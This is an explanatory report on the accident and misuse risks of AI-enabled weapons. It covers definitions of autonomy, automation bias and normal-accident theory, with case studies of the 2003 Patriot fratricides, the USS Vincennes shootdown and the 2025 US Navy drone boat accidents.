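# Accident and misuse risks from AI-enabled weapons systems

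## AI-enabled weapons, accidents and misuse

An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon, or software for directing one, that uses machine perception or decision-making to help find, choose or strike a target. Examples include ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, drones that steer themselves into a vehicle a pilot has picked, and software that ranks buildings for bombing. An accident is harm that the weapon's user did not intend, whether the machine, the crew or the organisation caused it. Misuse is the deliberate use of a weapon, or of AI that helps to build one, for an unlawful or unauthorised attack.

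### From detection to damage assessment

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps of an attack: detecting something, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, striking it and checking the result. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, Paul Scharre (2016) describes an American attack in which people carried out most of these steps. On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, an operations centre gave two F-15E crews the coordinates of a suspected mobile radar in Serbia. One aircraft launched a weapon that an officer on board steered by remote control, watching through an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an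 empty field. Reviewers who later studied the tape saw a clearly recognisable church and nothing they could identify as a radar.

Software could now do much of this work. A receiver can detect a radar's transmissions and compare them with a stored library of signals. A program can then rank the radar against other targets and pass it to an operator. CNAS (2021) reports that machines have also taken over the timing of fire and terminal guidance, and that the US military eventually fielded weapons with autonomous functions at every stage of an engagement. In terminal guidance, software steers a weapon through the last seconds of an attack on a target a person has already chosen. Recognition software can also help with damage assessment, which largely involves reading images.

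In Scharre's analysis, the F-15E officer did three jobs at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether attacking a radar justified the possible harm to a church, and standing ready to call off the attack if it went wrong. Satellite-guided bombs already make the first job unnecessary. Scharre thinks the other two may be far harder to automate, because the second takes moral and legal judgment for which a person can be held accountable, and the third takes the flexibility to respond to unplanned events.

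### Autonomy and human control

Under human approval, a person must authorise each strike. In the American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets and mortar rounds, radars track the incoming round, software marks off the sky around friendly aircraft, and an operator checks the target before pressing a button to let the gun fire. Under human supervision, the weapon strikes unless a person stops it. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can switch to human supervision, because a salvo of missiles may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. If a weapon has neither form of control, its user cannot intervene and finds out later what it did.

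The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The definition covers any weapon that can strike without a person approving the target. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile". *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, defines the profile as the set of conditions that must hold before the system uses force, such as a certain heat signature or shape. Neil Davison writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when. Autonomous weapons do not require AI, and a landmine, for example, meets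 the ICRC's definition.

Under the US Defense Department's 2023 definition, reproduced by DefenseScoop (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The 2012 text had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human". The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, points out that these categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is, and that states have not agreed on an international definition.

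In American usage, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it strikes only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. It is unclear how specific the group must be. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones hunt for them one by one, it is doubtful that a person chose those targets. The same article describes the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, says can carry out a whole mission alone. Its operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack, but a change of orders could turn it into an autonomous weapon without any change to the hardware.

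Terminal guidance falls outside both definitions if a person has actually chosen the target. The ICRC expressly excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already picked. A drone may still lose the chosen vehicle and lock on to a nearby one, but it has only a few seconds and a small area in which to make such an error.

Decision-support systems propose or rank targets for people to approve, so the ICRC lists them as a separate application of military AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when programmers built elaborate decision trees by hand. Developers now train models on large datasets instead. The models identify vehicles and soldiers in live video, or sift intercepted calls and social-media posts, and some systems also recommend targets.

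Such a system formally leaves the decision to a person, but that person may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports the bias as a cause of accidents in fields from aviation to medicine. People who have a computer's answer in front of them tend to stop looking for evidence against it, especially when time is short. An officer with a long list of proposed targets and little time for each is in that position, so a rule requiring human approval is weak evidence that the targets are carefully checked.

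### Why armed forces want them

Speed is the best-established reason for automating weapons. People cannot approve shots quickly enough to stop a large salvo of rockets, which is why so many countries bought supervised defences. Another reason is precision. Scharre credits guided munitions with a dramatic fall in civilian casualties and expects machines to outperform people at much of the flying and aiming. He also concedes, as advocates of these weapons often argue, that human soldiers make fatal mistakes too and that some deliberately commit atrocities.

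Jamming the radio link to a remotely piloted drone usually defeats it, but a drone that carries its own guidance can still finish the attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the target groups on their screens, and according to Just Security the quadcopters could correct their course even after losing the signal. Uncrewed weapons also keep soldiers out of danger, and many are cheap. Those arguments lay behind the Autonomous Warfare Command that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, though the figure covers drones in general and doesn't show how many were autonomous.

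Scharre found the value of supervised missile defence clear, but the value of offensive weapons with no human link much less clear. He argued that a capable air force could keep a short-range, jam-resistant connection to a nearby crewed aircraft. That was a reasonable answer for stealth drones in 2016, but it does little for an infantry unit with cheap quadcopters. He thought autonomous weapons against people were the hardest to justify, because attackers on foot are slow enough for someone to approve each shot.

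The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Operators supervise almost all of these weapons, with mines the main exception. The ICRC warns that militaries are now using them against more types of targets and in more places.

### Four causes of harm

UNIDIR defines an accident as a failure of the weapon system that harms someone. A drone that loses power and drops into the sea has failed, but this is an accident only if someone is harmed. The definition is too narrow for weapons with crews and commanders, because a weapon can work exactly as designed and still kill the wrong people if somebody sends it to the wrong place.

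Three of the four causes found across the cases produce accidents. One is poor engineering, which covers faults in design, code and testing. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the line's location was well known. Scharre cites estimates that ordinary commercial software contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, and that rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rate, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's, would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody could identify the harmful ones in advance.

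Inadequate training leaves operators unable to predict what a machine will do, or unwilling to doubt it. Training failures are often hard to separate from engineering failures. In 2009, the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447 froze over and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread the situation and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Better training or clearer instruments might have saved them.

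Careless deployment means using a weapon where it is unfit for the task, or without the safeguards it needs. With trained models, the usual problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A model that learned to recognise army trucks in desert photographs may do badly in snow, and the operator's screen may not show that anything is wrong. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks labelled patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The truck model's failure in snow would be poor engineering if the maker tested it only in the desert but claimed it would work elsewhere, and careless deployment if the maker stated the limit and a commander ignored it.

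Misuse, the fourth cause, can be hard to distinguish from the others. Suppose a commander has read a test report showing that her drones mistake one bus in ten for an army truck. She sends them to destroy trucks in a town on market day, and they hit a bus, killing passengers. This is misuse even though she did not intend those deaths, because the law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks and, in the ICRC's view, a commander must make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. She knew she could not make sure of this and launched anyway. If headquarters had never sent her the report, the same strike would have been an accident caused by careless deployment, and the blame would lie mainly with whoever failed to pass it on. Lawyers would no doubt disagree about how to classify cases with error rates between one in ten and one in ten thousand.

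In another hypothetical case, a coastal missile battery is operating under human supervision. Saboteurs broadcast a false signal that makes a ferry look like an attacking warship, and the battery fires before its crew can stop it. The event is both an accident and misuse, because the crew did not intend the strike but the saboteurs deliberately exploited someone else's weapon to cause it. Poor engineering contributed to the accident, since the designers let the battery fire in response to a signal that anyone could fake.

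### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one passes to the next before anyone can step in.

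His main example was the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed on their line, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. Pressure kept rising, so a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Each fault was small and preventable, but nobody had imagined that combination.

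Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons and added a measure he called damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before a person can correct it. It rises with the power of the warhead, the number of shots on board, the rate of fire, the area the weapon can reach and the time it runs unchecked. To isolate the effect of autonomy, he compared four ways of attacking enemy radars, two real and two hypothetical, and assumed that all four had the same fault, mistaking friendly or civilian objects for radars.

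| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong targets before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One for each Harpy already launched |
| Drone with human approval (hypothetical) | Operator approves each strike | Hours | One |
| Drone without human approval (hypothetical) | The weapon | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

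The possible damage differs from row to row, even though the fault is the same. Human approval provides what Perrow calls slack, because it separates each shot from the next and gives someone a chance to notice that the last one went wrong.

Deploying a weapon in large numbers makes the problem worse. Every copy runs the same software, so one bug or one successful hack may make all of them fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. People make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. Even a low error rate can produce many accidents. If a weapon wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 encounters, a large campaign with a million encounters would produce about a hundred such attacks.

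Most of this is reasoning from other industries. At the time of writing, Scharre said that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and he had inferred the possibility of mass fratricide (whole groups of weapons turning on their own side) rather than observed it. His argument also depends on a person paying attention. He admits that an operator may notice a failure only after the first wrong strike, and he compares some forms of supervision to a steering wheel in a self-driving car at motorway speed, which gives an inattentive driver only the illusion of control.

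### The case from high-reliability organisations

Other researchers study organisations that would be expected to have many disasters but have had few, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic control centres. They attribute this record to constant worry about failure, relentless training, authority for junior staff to react to surprises, and close study of near misses. On this view, good management can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe.

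Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. After losing USS *Thresher* in 1963, it began SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Forty years later an admiral told Congress that the Navy had lost only one submarine since then, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, and that *Scorpion* had never received SUBSAFE certification.

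That record is consistent with Perrow's theory, which holds only that accidents never fall to zero. But the theory is consistent with both one loss every three years and one loss in forty years, so it is of little help to a navy deciding what to build. SUBSAFE is good evidence that the accident rate depends heavily on the organisation.

It is more doubtful whether autonomous weapons could reach that standard. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose comparison of the two schools UNIDIR reproduces, found that they disagree even about backup systems, which one school sees as protection and the other as more parts that can interact. UNIDIR adds that safety competes with winning, as when a commander orders radio silence to surprise the enemy and loses the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down. Scharre considers it effectively impossible to hold many military services in many countries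 to SUBSAFE's rigour, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones.

Organisations also misjudge their own risks. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, fewer than a hundred missions later.

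## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy battery. The Royal Air Force (RAF), the US Army and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, all investigated. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, then studied Patriot and its crews for more than a decade. The full American reports are classified, and the public accounts differ on several points.

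### Two firing modes

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them by flight path and other signs, such as whether they answer a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the crew approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew intervenes, so a crew that hesitates allows the shot. These modes correspond to steps five and six on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces.

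Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. Patriot covers the much busier air below, and the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for operators to handle each one by hand, so crews switched to automatic. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the mode and began to rely on it.

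In 2003 the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop ballistic missiles. The units had no general assignment to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two RAF Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew of a nearby Patriot battery saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the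 pilot and navigator instantly.

The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on the many such missiles available around the world. They were so broad that a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado had an encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, that should have identified it as friendly. The system worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. The navigator checked his switches at the right times and did not know that the system had failed, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for aircraft without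 IFF. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes.

Neither a missile nor a friendly jet with a failed transponder can reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's query was not an independent check on its classification.

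The battery also had little contact with anyone who could have corrected the mistake. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, the other Tornado's IFF was working, and a crew who knew the jets were flying as a pair would have been more likely to overrule the software. McCarthy (2013) concludes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery relied on a single means of identification, which failed.

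The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, such as the supposed missile's whole approach and the time left once the symbol had appeared. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits may lose its radar if the target is a real anti-radiation missile, and the Army had trained these operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

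The board found that the crew had followed their rules and listed eight contributory factors. The broad criteria and the unreliable cockpit warning resulted from poor engineering. Training had not prepared the crew to recognise false alarms. The battery was carelessly sent into action without its communications equipment.

### The F-16

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 that was flying a combat mission, and the F-16 fired on the radar, according to FlightGlobal. The Defense Science Board adds only that the attacker believed the battery was the enemy's. The Board did not publish how the software had classified the F-16, what the Patriot crew saw or how long they had to act.

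A pilot who detects a lock-on cannot tell whether the radar's operators are about to fire. Better classification by Patriot might have prevented the lock-on, but the pilot also needed to know where the friendly batteries were.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some commanders wanted an extra check before any launch, so they put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*.

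In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, uses its own seeker to steer into the target. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

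US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, described in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026). One battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery was its target. The matching reports made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

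These accounts differ on what the radar detected and whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries, but he published this version fourteen years after the event. Central Command's version comes from a summary of the investigation. Either way, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence that they were right, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could easily make the same mistake. If Hawley is right, the standby rule gave people one chance to prevent the launch, and the director missed it, not realising that the order meant "fire".

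An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley writes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

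### Why the crews trusted the software

Patriot performed well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, its intended targets. The Defense Science Board counted nine that threatened defended areas. Patriot crews engaged all nine, eight with clear success and one with probable success.

The Board blamed the fratricides on three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units could not reliably share and compare sensor data, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but its crews were working with many friendly aircraft overhead.

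In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". American units had carried out eleven Patriot engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%.

The team traced the problem to "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated functions without working out what tasks this left for people or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but according to Hawley, developers did not fully correct the fault and trainers did not teach operators about it.

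Over about 25 years of upgrades, the crew's job also changed from operating the weapon to supervising it. A supervisor may watch the software work correctly for weeks and must then recognise, within seconds, the rare case in which it is wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call this a Catch-22 because designers automate a task they think the machine does better than people, then expect people to judge when the machine has done it badly. By their definition, a crew has "positive human control" only if it consciously reasons through each decision to fire rather than merely accepting the software's recommendation.

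The Army had not trained its crews for this kind of work. Its board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Operators practised set routines, and commanders took success in them as proof of readiness for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley placed much of the blame on the designers, trainers and commanders who had made these decisions years earlier. If he is right, the operators learned their automation bias largely from the Army.

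Hawley had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything. The laboratory did not publish a version until 2005, after the shootdowns, so outsiders cannot easily check this claim. Hawley, however, says his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting how many they will make or when.

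### The base-rate problem

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties in thirty days and nine engagements of enemy missiles, which it rounds to a ratio of 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, most alarms can be false even when the software is very accurate.

Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile but also mistakes a fraction *p* of friendly sorties for missiles. It will then raise 9 true alarms and 41,000 × *p* false ones:

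share of alarms that are false = 41,000*p* ÷ (41,000*p* + 9)

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of 1 in 20,500. With that value of *p*, the formula gives 2 ÷ 11, or 18%, the same figure that alarmed General Vane.

| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
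| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

If software classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, about four in five of its alarms would therefore still be false. Patriot's procedures suited a war with more enemy missiles relative to friendly flights. With 1,000 of each, for example, the same software would raise one false alarm for every 1,000 true ones, and a crew would be right to trust it.

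The number of sorties understates how many chances Patriot batteries had to misidentify a friendly aircraft, because several batteries could track the same one. The Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each of 60 fire units had seen every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million sightings, and the two shootdowns would amount to fewer than one per million. Testers would need about three million sightings without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a million.

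These are error rates for the software and the crew together. The software may have misclassified many more aircraft than the two that were lost, and operators may have caught the other mistakes, but the published figures do not show whether this happened.

There was even more reason to doubt that a target was an anti-radiation missile. All nine genuine engagements were against ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only target that an American Patriot crew shot down as an anti-radiation missile. The crew could not have known the final count in the first days of the war, but their commanders could have foreseen that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber Iraqi missiles, and could have set the criteria and trained the crews accordingly.

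### What the Army changed

Both the Board and Hawley's team recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them to a higher standard. The Board also wanted the Army to repair Mode 4 and to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

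The Army made more progress with equipment than with training. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. It does what commanders had tried to do with standby launchers, without the drawbacks of those launchers. After accepting that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement, the Army also tested a larger command post. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

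In 2005 and 2006, his team watched a unit prepare for a test of new software meant to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. Fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The team also demonstrated a course built on deliberate practice with expert instructors, with good results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving operators to new posts too soon; research suggests that they need several years just to become competent.

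Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had still not made training substantially longer, and that crews in tests still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as scripted. He concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Hawley was not a neutral observer, since he was judging how well the Army had followed his own advice, but the Defense Department's director of operational testing had also found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

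Hawley wants the Army to keep automatic mode, because a crew that trusts the software too little may let missiles through during a large salvo.

### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has automatic modes much like Patriot's. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contrasts how the Army and Navy use these modes. Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The crew can also switch on some automatic functions separately, such as IFF queries within a chosen area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

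A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises crews to send aircraft to investigate a contact that does not reply. But it also tells crews to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes, much as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado.

The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before.

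The Patriot crew accepted an incorrect classification, but teaching operators to distrust their equipment would not have prevented the *Vincennes* accident, in which the crew disregarded correct information. Operators need to know enough about the system, and have enough outside information, to tell which of its outputs to doubt. Both crews were expecting an attack and mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat.

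CSET's evidence does not show that the Navy's practice is safer. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained that crew, and it may reflect lessons from the accident. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down, though both aviators survived. Newdick reports that it almost shot down a second jet. A fair comparison would need to count the aircraft each system tracked without incident. But the cases support CSET's narrower claim that two services can use very similar technology in different ways and still have fatal accidents.

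### Rules and machine learning

Engineers wrote the criteria that Patriot used in 2003. The software did not learn them from data, so a critic could object that these accidents reveal little about modern AI.

Much of the Patriot evidence also applies to weapons that use machine learning. The base-rate calculation works for any classifier, because it depends only on error rates and the numbers of friendly and enemy objects. Hawley's findings about supervision also apply, since an operator sees the same symbol and has the same few seconds whether the label comes from a written rule or a neural network. An isolated crew would still lack the wider air picture, and units running the same model could still confirm one another's mistakes. The broad missile criteria were written by hand, but their problem resembles distribution shift, because they covered weapons from all over the world and suited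 conditions in Iraq badly.

A trained model might make fewer mistakes because it could learn differences between a descending jet and a missile that no engineer had thought to write down. It could also estimate the probability that an object is a missile, which commanders could adjust for the number of friendly aircraft in the area. But if the model made fewer mistakes, operators would get less practice in catching them. Hawley found that Patriot's developers had pursued technical fixes, including more AI, while the combination of software and crew remained unreliable.

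The methods of repair carry over less well to neural networks. The RAF's board could read Patriot's criteria, see that the Tornado had met them and recommend tighter ones, but a neural network contains no such list. Its developers can retrain it with more examples of descending jets, but they must then test whether the error has gone and whether new ones have appeared. Written rules also stay the same until somebody changes them, which gives crews time to learn their weaknesses. Hawley argues that operators learn when to trust a system only through experience with it, and each retraining could make some of that experience out of date.

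## The US Navy drone boat accidents of 2025

The drone boats that the US Navy tested off California in the summer of 2025 were new, whereas Patriot had been in service for 19 years when it shot down the Tornado. Several companies supplied the boats' hulls and the software that steered them. Two tests ended in accidents about a month apart. Nobody died, and there is no sign that either boat carried a weapon, but the Navy has since packed boats of the same model with explosives. The only published explanation points to the connection between one company's boat and another company's software.

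### The towed boat

At about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor, north-west of Los Angeles, for a Navy experiment. The uncrewed boat's engine came on, and the boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

The Navy confirmed most of this. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said a preliminary investigation had found that the boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The participants stopped work for a safety review and added new procedures. The Systems Command did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had caused this. It also declined to confirm sources'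 suggestion that the boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. In August, David Jeans of Reuters cited four people who said it was a BlackSea boat.

Later accounts are more definite than this evidence justifies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) states that a human participant sent the command, which the Navy had not said. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) attributes the accident to software failures and human error, but the only report it lists, from DefenseScoop, doesn't give those causes. The explanation matches what one anonymous person told Reuters.

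### The collision

In July, during a separate test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive describes a black boat approaching at high speed, riding up on a wave and crossing the bow of a motionless grey one, then apparently carrying on. Judging by eye, it identifies the black boat as a GARC and the grey one as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic.

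The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so the account of the cause rests on unnamed sources. The video is better evidence because, according to TRT World's version of the Reuters report, two sources verified it, the coastline matched images of the area, and one boat bore the marking GARC-096.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This is a single anonymous account, though it fits the Navy's statement about an inadvertent command.

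After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris was one of the companies whose autonomy software controlled some of the boats. The timing suggests officials doubted its product, but Reuters did not report that the product was running on either boat. The unit declined to comment, and L3Harris said it stood behind the product's "safety, integrity and capability".

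### One company's hull, another company's software

Buying boats and software separately lets the Navy replace poor software without scrapping the boat, and run boats from different builders together. BlackSea designed the GARC with an open systems architecture so that other companies' equipment can plug into it (Camargos Pereira, 2026, *BlackSea showcases high-speed combat USV*). Operators can steer a GARC by hand, give it a target to follow by radar, or control several as a swarm (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

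In a typical arrangement, an operator sets a task, such as patrolling a stretch of water. Autonomy software combines the task with radar, camera and position data to work out a course and speed. It sends these to the boat's controller, which the builder supplies and which moves the throttle and rudder. The controller sends back the boat's actual speed, engine state and any faults.

Besides a message format, the two programs need common rules for which program is in control, how long an order stays valid and what happens if the messages stop. Suppose one company writes its autonomy software so that an order for 10 knots stands until a new one replaces it, while the boatbuilder's controller cuts the engine unless it receives a new order every second. The boat will stop in the middle of a run, and the autonomy software may still list it as moving. Both programs would have worked as their makers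 intended and passed their makers' own tests.

Testing every combination of hull and autonomy package takes a lot of work. Three kinds of hull and three packages make nine pairs, and each update to a package requires retesting it on all three hulls.

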